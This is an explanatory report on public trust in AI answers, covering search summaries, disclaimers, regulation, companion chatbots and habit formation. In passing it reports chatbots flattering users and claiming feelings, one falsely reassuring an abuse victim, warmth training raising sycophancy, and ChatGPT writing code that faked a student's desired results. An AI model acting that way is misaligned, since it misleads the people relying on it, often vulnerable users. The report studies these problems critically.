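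The assistants had been improving. In the BBC's own results, the share of answers with significant problems fell from 51% in a smaller test earlier in 2025 to 37% in the joint study, according to the full report by the EBU and BBC. The companies have since replaced the models behind all four assistants, so 45% is probably too high for late 2026. But the EBU does not seem to have repeated the study. In July 2026 it was still quoting the October 2025 figures, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026). The broadcasters also compete with these assistants for audiences, so a test by someone else would be useful.

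The news results don't carry over directly to Google's search page either, because Google mostly leaves hard news out of AI Overviews. Google says it shows AI Overviews where it has "high confidence in the quality of the responses" (quoted in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, 2026). Health searches are a better test of that claim. Chapekis and colleagues cite a 2025 study of searches about baby care and pregnancy, which found a summary on 84% of results pages. The summaries gave inconsistent information and often lacked medical warnings.

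Ordinary search results are not always safer than AI answers. In August 2026 the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, put 30 questions based on propaganda to six chatbots and four search engines. After Russia shelled a monastery in Kyiv, for example, they asked why Ukraine had bombed it. *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that the chatbots were more likely than the search engines to challenge the false claims. A reader who distrusted a chatbot's correction and checked the search results instead could have ended up worse informed. The test was small and covered only one kind of falsehood, but it suggests that clicking away from an AI answer is not always good judgement.

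### What people say about trusting and checking

Surveys in 2026 found that people trust search engines far more than AI. The YouGov study asked about each kind of service in general. The Reuters Institute's *Overview and key findings of the 2026 Digital News Report* (2026), which covers 48 countries and territories, asked about trust in news, and GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, gives the report's figure for search engines. The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025) is a year older but covers AI summaries most directly. It asked people in six countries who had seen an AI answer in their search results whether they trusted such answers.

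| Survey | Search engines | AI |
|---|---|---|
| YouGov, Great Britain, 2026 | 77% | 31% for AI assistants; 49% among people who search with them |
| Reuters Institute, 48 markets, 2026 (news only) | 32% | 20% for chatbots |
| Reuters Institute, six countries, 2025 | – | 50% for AI answers in search, among people who had seen one |

The questions differ too much for an exact comparison, but AI answers on a search page seem to get more trust than chatbots get from the public as a whole. This would fit with people judging the answers partly by the page they appear on. Familiarity with AI could also explain the difference, since YouGov's figure for people who already search with AI is almost the same as the 50%.

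Asking whether people "use AI" has become difficult for the same reason. Only 4% of people in Britain told the Reuters Institute they used chatbots for news weekly, the lowest share in the survey, and only 6% trusted chatbots' answers. Yet one in five Britons use AI to access news, according to an Ofcom survey reported in *One in five Britons now using AI to access news* (Ponsford, 2026). The Reuters Institute counted only standalone chatbots, so people who encounter AI inside other services may explain part of the gap.

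Many people say they check the sources of AI answers. In the Reuters Institute's 2025 survey, a third of those who had seen AI answers in search said they consistently clicked through to the sources, while 28% said they rarely or never did. Trust also depended on the subject, and many people said they verified answers on health or politics elsewhere. In 2026, 42% of people who used chatbots for news said they always or often clicked through to the original source, but only one person in ten used chatbots for news, so that is about 4% of the public. *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) reports a lower figure for ChatGPT, with one user in four claiming to click through.

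These claims don't fit the browsing records. If a third of people clicked on a source even half the time, and searched as often as everyone else, about one visit in six to a page with a summary would end in such a click. Pew recorded one in a hundred. Pew missed some clicks because it checked only the first three sources in each summary, and it studied Americans, while the claims came from people in six countries. Neither difference is likely to explain a gap that large. Agarwal and Sen likewise found that links inside summaries produced only about 8% of clicks.

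People who say they check AI answers are probably sincere. Someone who remembers checking a worrying answer about a medicine may think of herself as a person who checks, and forget the forty others she accepted that week. Browsing records also miss some real checking. If someone closes the browser to phone a pharmacist, Pew's method would record that as the end of a session. But a survey that asks people whether they check measures what they think a sensible person does. It is fairly good evidence that checking is still the accepted norm, though it does not reliably show how often people check.

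### Warnings under the answer

Companies that want people to be more careful with AI have mostly added small-print disclaimers, like the "AI can make mistakes" notices in ChatGPT and Gemini. The Behavioural Insights Team, a British consultancy that began as a government unit, wrote in *AI & Human Behaviour* (October 2025) that to its knowledge nobody had tested the effect of such disclaimers.

*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) lists several experiments on disclaimers. One showed medical students the standard ChatGPT warning while they used the chatbot to work out diagnoses. Another gave people wrong AI advice on law school entrance test questions and numerical estimates, and added a disclaimer, highlighted parts of the advice or withheld the direct answer. Measures of this kind can reduce over-reliance, but the effect varies with the task and the person, according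 to the research review in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (Zhou, Tu and colleagues, 2026). These experiments used set tasks, so they don't show how a disclaimer affects someone who has seen it every day for two years.

Zhou and colleagues tested warnings stronger than small print on 500 American adults, whom they randomly divided into five groups. The comparison group saw only the line "AI can make mistakes" below five example conversations about health. The other four groups first went through a set of cards, each describing one risk and giving an example of a bad answer. Each card stayed on the screen for at least five seconds and included a question about how important the risk was. Two groups read about risks of AI in general and two about risks to health, and one group in each pair also read why language models make such errors.

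The cards lowered trust. On a five-point scale, average trust in AI for health information was 3.13 in the comparison group and 2.73 among people who had seen cards, a difference of 0.45 standard deviations, which is usually considered small to medium. Cards about health lowered trust by 0.26 standard deviations more than cards about AI in general. Explaining how the errors arise made no clear difference.

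The researchers had also expected the cards to make people more confident about deciding when to use AI, but overall they did not. Confidence was 3.97 in the comparison group and 3.85 among people who had seen the cards, a difference that could easily be due to chance. People who had done well on a two-question quiz about AI gained some confidence from the cards, while those who had done badly gained none and lost more trust. The cards reduced confidence among people who don't much enjoy hard thinking.

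The effect of the warnings also varied by subject. People who had seen the cards were less inclined to choose AI over ordinary search for medical questions and for help with a disability or long-term condition, but the cards hardly changed how keen they were to use AI for company when lonely.

It is hard to say whether any of this was an improvement, because Zhou and colleagues measured attitudes and did not ask anyone to accept or reject an answer. The drop in trust could mean that people would accept fewer wrong answers, fewer right ones, or neither. Every group also saw some kind of warning, so the experiment can't show what the standard line does compared with no line. Few companies would make customers go through a set of cards before a search.

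### Sources, explanations and pauses

In principle, a link to a source is more useful than a general warning because it helps people judge a particular answer. Most summaries already have links. In Pew's data, 88% cited three or more sources, but almost nobody clicked on them. Leaving the page to read a source may be too much trouble, as going through the V-chip's five menus was.

*To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) compared ways of helping people judge AI answers drawn from a document. Some participants had only the document. Others also had either an explanation written by an AI model or a tool called TopK, a name that usually refers to selecting the passages most relevant to a question. Compared with people who had only the document, those given the explanation accepted the AI's answers more often and trusted the AI more, while those given TopK accepted the answers less often. Participants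 did not trust the explanation itself more than the other aids, so it seems to have raised their trust in the answers without their noticing.

Older research that Zhou and colleagues review also found that explanations increased reliance without making people better at telling right recommendations from wrong ones. A search summary is itself a fluent explanation written by an AI, so adding more explanation would probably make people more willing to stop at the summary. Putting the sentence from the source next to the claim it supports looks more promising, though none of these studies tested this on a search page.

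Expressions of uncertainty have a better record. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) reviews several studies in which people relied less on a model that expressed doubt. One study it discusses also found that people noticed when a model's answers were inconsistent but were much worse at noticing when they were incorrect. A summary that is consistently wrong would therefore be the hardest to catch. But expressing doubt helps only if the system expresses more of it about its wrong answers than its right ones. If it hedges everything, the hedges are no more useful than the small print.

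Another approach, which psychologists call cognitive forcing, is to slow people down. The interface asks users to give their own answer first, makes them wait before they see the AI's, or hides it until they click. The Behavioural Insights Team, summarising research that includes work from 2021, reports that these steps can reduce acceptance of wrong answers. But in the first studies they did not make people more accurate overall than simpler designs did, and participants often found that they took more effort. Presumably some people also rejected good advice. The team recommends randomised trials of pauses and disclaimers in real products, which search engine companies could run more easily than anyone else.

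People use search engines to save time, so making them pause before an answer suits search poorly. Agarwal and Sen's results suggest a less intrusive option. If a summary lower down the page leaves clicking unchanged, Google could place it below the first few results for questions about medicines or money and keep it at the top for simple facts, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. Readers would then see some sources before the answer without having to read a warning or wait. It is unknown whether this would make their beliefs more accurate, because the experiment measured clicks and satisfaction, and readers can click on unreliable websites.

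### Labels in European law

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design AI systems that deal directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious. Companies whose systems generate text, images, sound or video must mark the output in a form that software can detect. An organisation that publishes AI-written text to inform the public on matters of public interest must disclose that AI wrote it, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. The Act set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for these duties, and the amendments that softened the AI literacy duty gave companies a few extra months to add the machine-readable marks for systems already on the market.

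These rules change little for someone reading a search summary. Google's box already has "AI" in its name, so readers can tell that AI wrote it, just as the word "Ad" tells them that a result is paid. Neither label indicates whether the information is correct. The machine-readable marks may help other software recognise AI text that people have copied elsewhere, but readers can't see them.

Labels can also backfire. Zhou and colleagues cite a study in which certifying an AI system raised people's trust before they had used it and made them less vigilant. Article 50 requires disclosure, not certification, so the effect may not carry over, but the label's designers should test for it. *AI is becoming an information gateway* (Simon, 2026) reports that across nine countries, an average of only 24% of people said they had seen a label on AI-made content in the past week. In the same countries,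 38% had used generative AI to get information that week, according to *AI information gateway use grows, but audiences still reject AI-made news* (Abu-Fadel, 2026).

### Britain's measures on Google

The United Kingdom has treated AI summaries as a competition issue. In October 2025 the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) gave Google "strategic market status" in search, including AI Overviews and AI Mode. This status lets the regulator set rules for how one powerful company behaves. In January 2026 the CMA proposed that publishers should be able to keep their content out of Google's AI features without leaving its ordinary search results, and that Google should properly attribute the content it uses. It also proposed screens on Android phones and in Chrome that ask people to choose a search engine.

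Of these proposals, only the choice screen asks users to make a decision, but they would be deciding which search engine to use, not whether to see AI summaries. A person who prefers Google's results would have to take its summaries too. Better attribution could give people more sources to check, if the links are easy to see and readers use them.

The opt-out is for publishers, many of whom have lost readers. The Reuters Institute, citing the analytics company Chartbeat, reports that ordinary Google search sent a third less traffic to more than 2,500 websites in November 2025 than a year earlier. Agarwal and Sen think such controls are worthwhile but doubt they would bring the visits back. If one newspaper withdraws, Google can still write a summary from other sources, and the reader still stops at the summary.

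An opt-out could also make AI answers worse if many good publishers withhold their work, as Agarwal and Sen warn. Readers would have little means of noticing, because the summary would still appear in the same box at the top of the page. Those who had learned to rely on it when it drew on better sources would probably continue to do so.

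## Companion chatbots: trust through attachment

A companion chatbot is a program that people talk to for company, affection or emotional support. Replika, which the company Luka launched in 2017, is the longest-running and had more than 30 million users by August 2024. Customers name their Replika, design its appearance and decide whether it is a friend or a romantic partner. Luka advises them to treat it as a friend rather than an assistant.

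Users don't keep to the division between companion chatbots and general assistants. For *She's Like a Person but Better* (2025), Manoli, Pauketat and colleagues surveyed 204 people who spent more than three hours a week with either Replika or ChatGPT, and interviewed 30 heavy users. Some confided in ChatGPT about their emotions, and some used Replika to help them write. Users of both products described deep attachment to the chatbot while denying that it had real human qualities such as sentience.

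Attachment is different from trust, since someone can be fond of a chatbot and ignore its advice. But attachment gives people a reason to keep coming back and to share their worries. Companion users notice a change in the chatbot's tone, whereas hardly anyone in Agarwal and Sen's experiment noticed when the AI summaries disappeared from their search pages.

### From convenience to habit

*Generative Confidants* (Volpato, Stumpf and DeBruine, 2026) gives the fullest account of how this kind of trust grows. The researchers recruited 24 adults who already used general chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude for emotional support at least once a week. None was taking medication for mental health. For two weeks, the participants filled in a diary form after each such conversation, producing 92 entries, and 22 of them also shared a total of 75 transcripts. Volpato then interviewed all 24 participants.

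Convenience came first, and all 24 participants mentioned it. Most liked how quickly a chatbot replied, many liked that it was always available, and some didn't want to burden their friends. Half recalled their first impressions, and several had seen no point in telling a robot how they felt. Nine were already using the chatbot for other things when a conversation turned personal, "accidentally" or "almost as a joke". Because the chatbot was already part of their day, as the search box was when it began to show AI answers, they never had to decide whether to start using a companion chatbot.

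Eleven participants said their trust grew when they checked what the chatbot told them. One found its advice almost the same as her doctor's, and others looked at its sources. Seventeen then learned to personalise the replies by rewriting their instructions, giving feedback or explaining more about their lives. One participant liked the chatbot because "I have trained it to respond how I want it to respond."

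Customising a chatbot can increase a user's trust in it without making its answers more accurate. Comparing an answer with a doctor's gives some evidence that it is right, whereas adjusting a chatbot until its answers feel right shows only that it now suits the user. Volpato and colleagues draw on the sociologist Niklas Luhmann, who held that trust involves weighing risks and benefits, while familiarity can exist without doing so. They suspect that customising a chatbot produces a familiarity that feels like trust.

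In the last phase, which 11 people described, the conversations became a habit. After six months, one participant would pick up the phone and start typing without thinking about the subject, "as an emotional dump". Another thought of the chatbot as perhaps a best friend. The order of these phases rests on what people remembered in a single interview, because two weeks of diaries are too short to show a habit forming. The study also excluded people who had tried a chatbot for comfort and given up.

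### What the chatbots wrote

In the transcripts, the chatbots' messages averaged 266 words and the users' 38. In 42 of the 75 conversations, the chatbot asked a personal question within its first three messages. Chatbots complimented or encouraged 16 of the participants and reminded 12 that the chatbot would always be available. With eight participants, they claimed to have a presence or feelings, using phrases such as "I feel this in my bones".

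Volpato and colleagues conclude that this steady warmth helps build trust and also seems to discourage people from remembering that they are talking to a machine. The second claim is harder to accept. Of the 24 people interviewed, 22 described the chatbot as having both human-like and machine-like qualities, and 21 said that they controlled the conversation and judged the answers for themselves. They remembered that it was a machine, at least when a researcher asked. One found it "a bit difficult to face" that the chatbot did not understand what they were saying. People may well be less aware of this in the middle of a conversation, but nobody compared them with users of a plainer-spoken chatbot.

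One participant had cut off contact with an abusive relative who knew where he lived, and he was afraid of being found. The chatbot assured him that it had seen many people in his situation and that none of their abusers had found or harassed them, though it had no such experience. The reply was kind, but if he believed it, he might have taken fewer precautions. Thirteen participants worried about misleading or inappropriate answers, and 12 about flattery, addiction or isolation.

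### Perhaps conscious, and just a machine

In *Wild dreams and small routines*, Depounti and Natale (2025) use domestication theory directly. In late 2023, Depounti interviewed 20 women aged 22 to 61, found through online groups for Replika users. All opened the app at least once a day.

Many of the women entertained extraordinary ideas about their Replika. Cynthia thought it might be a new species. María felt an "energetic exchange" with it and couldn't say where its consciousness came from. Jessica called it "semi-sentient" because it gave answers she had not typed in, but added that she knew it was an AI. Several moved back and forth like this within one interview.

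The same women also used Replika for mundane things. When Julie couldn't find paneer in a shop, she texted her Replika, and it suggested tofu. Melissa told hers she would be mopping the floor, and it proposed music and a "mopping party". Most chatted with it on a schedule, once in the morning and again after work. Some logged in partly to collect the coins and gems the app gives for logging in seven days in a row.

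Chores wore away the novelty of radio, but Depounti and Natale argue that fantasy helped Replika become part of the chores. Science fiction first drew some of the women to the app, and the possibility that someone was there then made errands more fun. Julie told an interviewer that Replika had suggested tofu, which she probably wouldn't have mentioned if the suggestion had come from a recipe website.

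The idea that a Replika might have feelings could affect users without their having to commit to it. Depounti and Natale call it a low-intensity myth, the Italian theorist Peppino Ortoleva's term for stories that touch on the great questions without requiring firm belief. They compare it to newspaper horoscopes, whose readers need not believe in astrology. A user can wonder whether her Replika feels pain and still treat it as an app when she claims her in-app coins. Replika became ordinary while staying strange, whereas the wireless became ordinary when cabinet-makers made it look less strange.

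Depounti and Natale set out to show that the two attitudes coexist, and they recruited from groups of enthusiasts, so their interviews are weak evidence of how common the combination is. The interviews are more useful for showing how trust in a chatbot as a companion spreads to its advice. Jasmine, who described her relationship with Replika as a marriage, used it to decide what to eat while she was still figuring out a health problem. Hannah used hers to understand the news. Taniyah thought her Replika reasoned better than she could because it had "an objective view". Some of Volpato's participants also called their chatbots objective, but neither study checked the advice.

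### Warmer models make more mistakes

Experiments published in *Nature* in April 2026 give a reason to check it. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) trained five language models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's Llama, to sound warmer. They had GPT-4o rewrite the chatbot's side of 1,617 real ChatGPT conversations to be more empathetic and informal while keeping the content the same, then trained the models on the rewritten versions.

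They then put the same questions to the original and warm versions. The questions covered trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine, all with answers that could be marked right or wrong. The original models got between 4% and 35% wrong, depending on the task. Warm training raised the chance of a wrong answer by 7.43 percentage points on average, with the largest rise, 8.6 points, on medical questions. (The abstract speaks of rises of 10 to 30 points, but the averages are the safer figures.)

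The gap between warm and original models changed with what else was in the user's message:

| The user's message | Extra wrong answers from the warm model, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Question only | 7.43 |
| Question, with admiration or deference towards the model | 5.24 |
| Question, with the user's own wrong belief | 11 |
| Question, with sadness | 11.9 |
| Question, with a wrong belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

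The rows come from separate statistical models, so small differences between them mean little. The warm models were more sycophantic than the originals, meaning they agreed more often with users' mistaken beliefs.

Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style. These models' error rates ranged from 3 points above the originals' to 13 points below, so training on these conversations did not in itself cause the warm models' extra errors. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, apart from one small model on one test, so a company that ran only those tests would probably miss the problem. Instructing a model to be warm, without any training, had a weaker and less consistent effect.

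In Volpato's study, warm and personal replies were part of why people trusted the chatbot, and 22 of the 24 participants described turning to it in a bad mood and feeling better during or after the conversation. If the same warmth makes a model less accurate, and least accurate with sad people, then attachment leads to misplaced reliance, because people trust the model more when they have less reason to. In the earlier example, a system gave 20 wrong answers in 100 and the user accepted 40% of them, or 8. If warm training added 7 errors and she still accepted 40%, she would accept about 11 wrong answers, or about 13 if she was sad. She would believe more false things even though her over-reliance rate had not changed.

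Ibrahim and colleagues scored models, not people, so whether users accept more of a warm model's errors remains untested. Users' sadness and mistaken beliefs widened the gap more than expressions of closeness to the model, which had no significant effect. The five models date from 2024, and companies with more elaborate training may avoid the problem, but Ibrahim and colleagues expect many makers of companion apps to keep using simple methods like those in the study. They suggest training models on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as the replies of skilled therapists, but have not tried this.

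### When the company changes the companion

Users of companion chatbots spend months personalising a product that a company can alter overnight. In February 2023 Luka added filters to its chatbot Replika that ended erotic role-play, which had been part of some customers' relationships with it. Luka restored the feature the next month for people who had joined before the change.

Months later, some of the women Depounti interviewed were still trying to explain what had happened. Cynthia believed that her Replika had suffered. It had told her that it felt pain, and although she wondered whether it was making this up, she thought that Replikas had feelings and that their programming kept them from saying so. Shanae came to the opposite view after several updates. She said her Replika used to have emotions and opinions about books and politics, but now "he's just an AI". The women had formed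 beliefs about what they were talking to, and when the product changed, they revised those beliefs and kept using the app. However, the interviewees were recruited through an invitation in a Replika group, which people who had left in anger were much less likely to answer.

In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, with GPT-5. *Emotional Reliance on AI*, a research workshop report by Cheong, Chen and colleagues, quotes Reddit users who had lost a "therapist" or a "creative partner". "I lost my only friend overnight," one wrote. Manoli and colleagues recount that complaints were so widespread that OpenAI temporarily brought GPT-4o back and worked on making GPT-5 "warmer and friendlier".

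Cheong and colleagues write that only some users mind when a chatbot's tone or personality changes. OpenAI found that casual users hardly cared about a chatbot's tone, while the heaviest 1% of users wanted its voice and personality to stay the same. In online groups, people whose chatbot had lost its earlier personality wrote elaborate instructions or paid for a premium subscription to restore it.

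Both changes were re-domestication from outside, like Amazon's withdrawal of its recording setting. But companion users had more to lose than most Echo owners, and both companies made concessions. The users' protests also pushed OpenAI towards more warmth, the trait that raised error rates in the *Nature* experiments. OpenAI had earlier reversed an update to GPT-4o because it made the model too sycophantic. Nobody seems to have tested whether the people who mourned GPT-4o missed its agreeableness or something else, such as a shared history.

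### Four laws in two states

Most of the new rules protect minors. In a 2025 survey that Volpato and colleagues cite, 72% of American teenagers had used an AI companion at least once, and 52% used one at least a few times a month. Several families have blamed chatbots for a child's death. California named its latest law after Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide in 2025. The legislators who wrote it say ChatGPT had coached him.

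New York and California have each passed two laws:

| Law | Start | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| New York's first law | 5 November 2025 | All users must get a notice that they are not talking to a human, when they begin (once a day is enough) and every three hours |
| California's SB 243 | January 2026 | A published procedure for users who mention suicide or self-harm; for known minors, a notice that the chatbot is AI and a reminder every three hours to take a break |
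| California's SB 1119, or Adam's Law | Signed 10 September 2026 | For under-18s, age checks, limits that only a parent can lift, measures against flattery and emotional manipulation, alerts to parents about self-harm, independent audits |
| New York's second law | 1 January 2027 | For under-18s, a ban on 12 kinds of "unsafe" feature, including claims to be a real person with feelings |

The laws also differ in who can sue. Only the attorney general can enforce New York's first law, with penalties of up to $15,000 a day that go into a suicide prevention fund, according to the law firm Manatt's *New York’s Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect*. Under SB 243, an injured user can sue for at least $1,000 per violation, according to another law firm, ZwillGen. Adam's Law also lets families sue over several of its main protections, according to the California State Senate's *A Victory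 for Children*. New York's second law again relies on the attorney general, but a court could order a company to shut down its chatbot, Levy (2026) reports in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*.

### Keeping children out

Age limits act on appropriation, before a young person has made a companion part of daily life. Character.AI, whose users chat with invented characters, went furthest voluntarily, announcing in October 2025 that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s by 25 November and limit them to two hours a day until then. Like the toddler's truce, the ban requires nothing of parents. But the company has to know who is under 18, and the ban covers only its own product. A teenager who loses a character there can confide in a general chatbot, as many adults do.

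The newer laws cover more products and address age directly. Adam's Law uses an age-bracket signal that another California law already requires. LaCasse notes in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* that New York's second law makes companies offer more than one way to check age, including one that needs no government ID, and delete the data afterwards.

### Reminding people that it is a machine

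The three-hour reminders act on routinisation, since they interrupt use that has already become regular, but they seem badly matched to the routines researchers have found. Depounti's interviewees checked in with Replika in the morning and the evening, the way a couple might text each other. In Manoli's survey, heavy users are people who spend more than three hours a week with a chatbot, and they might never spend three hours in one sitting. New York's daily notice at the start of use would at least reach such people.

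Most of them already know that the companion is an AI, however, which is all the notice will say. The women who thought Replika might be conscious knew it too. The closest thing to a test of such reminders is Replika's stock statement that it is an AI and has no feelings. Depounti and Natale found that the women disliked this statement, and that it set off the speculation it was supposed to prevent. Cynthia heard it as a sign that Replikas were "oppressed". This evidence comes from a few devoted users, and a notice from the app might work better than a line spoken by the companion, which users can take as part of the story. Still, it suggests that lawmakers were trying to correct a false belief that few users hold outright. The health warnings that Zhou and colleagues tested also hardly changed people's wish to use AI for company when lonely.

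### Limits that only a parent can lift

Adam's Law requires chatbots to start every child with notifications off, a time limit and limited memory of past conversations, and only a parent can change these settings. Unlike with the V-chip, the limits stay on if a parent does nothing. The notification and time limits act on routinisation, while the memory limit acts earlier, on the personalisation that helped Volpato's participants trust their chatbots.

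These limits also have drawbacks. A chatbot that can't remember last week's conversation may give worse advice about an ongoing problem. Children will also ask their parents to switch the limits off, and some may say that everyone else's parents have agreed.

### Changing what the chatbot writes

The boldest rules concern the chatbot's language. They work partly at commodification, by stopping a company from presenting its product to a child as a friend with feelings, and partly at appropriation, by limiting the flattery and claims of affection that help a user make the chatbot her own. California makes companies liable if they don't take reasonable measures against romantic role-play, excessive praise and manipulation that fosters reliance or isolates a child. New York's second law prohibits chatbots from suggesting to a child that they have emotions, opinions or a relationship with the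 child, and from using flattery or encouraging secrecy.

These measures address the fault that Ibrahim and colleagues found more directly than any reminder does, because they change the warmth itself. They are also the hardest to define. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a non-profit group, told Levy that it was unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". In one of Volpato's transcripts, a chatbot told a struggling student that submitting a research proposal under such circumstances was "monumental". A regulator might call this flattery, though a friend might say the same thing. The rules also address praise more directly than accuracy, so a company could comply with a chatbot that is cooler in tone but still wrong.

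There is no good evidence yet on the effect of any of these laws. New York's first has been in force for 13 months, and its second hasn't taken effect. From July 2027, companies must send California annual reports that include how often they referred users to crisis services, according to the law firm Bass, Berry & Sims. Those figures will matter for safety, but they won't show whether teenagers believe fewer wrong answers or feel less attached. Levy reports that eight states sued OpenAI in October 2026 under ordinary consumer protection law, accusing it of hurting children and deceiving adults.

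The California Chamber of Commerce opposed an early draft of Adam's Law unless legislators amended it, but called it a step in the right direction (*SB 1119 (Padilla) Companion Chatbots*, 2026). OpenAI supported the law (Lecher, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, 2026).

### Whether attachment is a harm

Many users object to having their attachment treated as a problem. Thirteen of Volpato's 24 participants described stigma or conflict over their use, and one spoke of "quite harsh judgement" from people who didn't understand why anyone would turn to a chatbot. This is the same sort of moral framing that kept satellite dishes off middle-class houses, and it likewise makes people keep quiet. María told Depounti "I'm not delusional," and then admitted to some embarrassment. Hidden use is hard to correct, because a friend who might question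 a chatbot's advice never hears about it. Volpato and colleagues think stigma may put off some people who would benefit and make isolated people rely more on the chatbot.

Most of Volpato's participants also reported feeling calmer, lighter or more motivated afterwards. The study cites an estimate that at least 70% of people with mental illness worldwide receive no treatment, so for many the alternative to a chatbot is no help. But nearly half of the participants wanted chatbots to have closer links with human support to protect vulnerable people, and several would not recommend chatbots to someone with severe depression.

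Researchers also disagree. Of the 13 at Cheong and colleagues' workshop, slightly more than half thought that emotional reliance on AI was not fundamentally different from earlier dependence on technology, such as social media. Others replied that a chatbot, unlike a television character, adapts to its user, and that it belongs to a company that may shut it down. The group saw few features as clear risks, mainly sycophancy and human-like presentation, and some thought users should be free to choose even those.

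Cheong and colleagues are more worried, arguing that people who get used to a chatbot that never tires of listening may lose patience with friends who do. Their prediction could be true, but the closest thing to a test is an experiment with ChatGPT that Volpato and colleagues cite. Participants who talked to it for longer than the study required reported socialising less and depending on it more. They chose how long to talk, so loneliness may have led to the longer conversations.

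The case for intervening is stronger where attachment leads someone to act on bad advice. Melissa loses nothing by enjoying her mopping party, even if she is fond of the program. But an error in the advice given to Jasmine about her diet, or to the man afraid of his relative, could hurt them. Both are adults, as were all of Volpato's and Depounti's participants, but the newest laws in both states protect only people under 18.

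## Do habits of trusting AI settle early?

Most American teenagers had already tried a companion chatbot when New York's first companion law took effect. Whether the law came too late depends on how quickly habits of trusting AI settle and whether they stay settled. Some behavioural scientists think these habits are becoming fixed now, but researchers who interview regular users find that people repeatedly reconsider them.

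### From experiment to lock-in

The Behavioural Insights Team, which wants companies to test pauses and disclaimers in real products, argued for acting early in October 2025. It described four stages. People first experiment with AI on simple tasks, such as drafting emails. If AI seems useful, using it becomes a habit, and they move on to riskier tasks without adding oversight. In the third stage, path dependency, the habit shapes how they organise their work and what colleagues expect, so other tools become harder to adopt even if they are better. In the last, institutional lock-in, organisations have built their procedures around the early practice, and changing it is slow and expensive.

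The team thought this was happening with little planning. It cites a 2024 Microsoft survey in which 75% of knowledge workers worldwide used generative AI, and 46% of those users had started within the previous six months. Because the number of users was growing so quickly, the team called the next 6 to 18 months decisive. That period ends between April 2026 and April 2027, so by the team's estimate, the chance to shape these habits has either passed or has a few months left.

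Fast growth is a reason to act quickly, but it doesn't show how long habits take to settle. For that, the team compares AI with older technologies. One is the QWERTY keyboard, which people still use although more efficient layouts exist. But switching layouts requires learning to type again, while a chatbot user can start checking answers right away. Another is the smartphone, which the team says made constant use normal "within a decade". That is much longer than 18 months, and the WeChat users who limited their social feed changed their habits after they were established.

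Television fits the argument better. It overtook newspapers in Roper's polls between 1959 and 1961 and kept its lead for more than 20 years, and the dispute over Roper's wording doesn't undermine that steadiness. However, nearly nine in ten American homes had a set by 1961, so viewers seem to have decided whom to believe after they had got used to watching. If AI follows the same order, the decisive period for trust may come after most people have started using it.

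### Acting before anyone knows the effects

David Collingridge, a British writer on technology policy, explained in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) why governments find it hard to choose when to intervene in a technology. While it is new, they can change it easily, but they don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, businesses and households depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive. People now call this the control dilemma.

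American schools have had trouble restricting AI both early and late. Los Angeles and New York first blocked ChatGPT when they had almost no evidence about its effects, and soon relented. They had more experience when they restricted AI again in 2026, but by then it was built into New York's school software, and neither district could control its use at home.

These reversals also count against the last stage of the Behavioural Insights Team's chain. A school system that can reverse itself twice in under four years is not locked in, though a bank that has rebuilt its procedures around AI might find reversal much harder. Collingridge advised favouring decisions that people can easily undo if they turn out to be wrong. New York's ban fits this advice because it covers a single school year.

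Software complicates the dilemma because companies can change an AI product no matter how many people depend on it, as Amazon did with its recording setting and OpenAI did with GPT-4o. So governments and schools lose much of their control as AI spreads, while companies keep most of theirs.

### A cycle with no settled end

Between May and September 2025, Viana, Erickson and colleagues interviewed 36 graduate student workers at one American university, 35 of whom used language models. Their paper, *If You're Not Doing It, Somebody Else Is* (2026), describes a repeating cycle of risk, mitigation and justification, which is quite different from lock-in.

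The cycle starts when a user notices a failure and sees a risk. One doctoral student who had relied on ChatGPT to write code in R, a programming language for statistics, discovered that they had forgotten how to set up a basic data table. Later, a graph stayed the same whatever data the student put in. ChatGPT had written a function that generated the results the student wanted, and the student had accepted it without noticing.

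Mitigation is what people do to limit the damage. The student went back to programming forums and documentation, and now uses ChatGPT only as a last resort. Another participant wanted a recipe that used only the food in the house, and learned to write more exact requests after ChatGPT suggested extra ingredients three times in a row. Of the 36 participants, 31 described checking answers outside the model, and 22 had stopped using it for particular tasks.

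People come to tolerate the remaining risk by justifying their use of AI. The student with the graph decided that ChatGPT was fine for work that didn't have to be completely accurate. A Burmese-speaking student, who used it to write in English, compared it to a calculator and defended that view to sceptical professors. These justifications last until the next failure, when the cycle begins again.

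Viana and colleagues think people may keep using AI out of compliance, whereas the usual theories of technology adoption treat continued use as a sign of satisfaction. Workloads and competition favour people who use AI, so refusing it means falling behind. "If you're not doing it, somebody else is," one participant said. The researchers contrast compliance with satisfaction and preference rather than with trust, but their interviews also show that people can keep using AI after losing trust in it. Twenty-five of the 36 participants described losing trust in the models, and all but one of the 36 still used them.

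However, pressure explains only part of this. When participants justified their use, 29 mentioned efficiency and 17 mentioned their institution's demands. Someone who finds a tool unreliable but quick may be willing to use it even without pressure.

The evidence that the cycle never ends is weaker than the evidence for its steps. The researchers interviewed each participant once, so they know about earlier cycles only from participants' memories. They also found that later cycles often finish sooner, because people reuse the limits and justifications they worked out before. If the cycle gets shorter each time, the habit may be settling.

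### When new models reopen the question

Viana and colleagues think that language models change too often for people to settle on one way of using them. A new model every few months could make people keep reconsidering how far to trust them.

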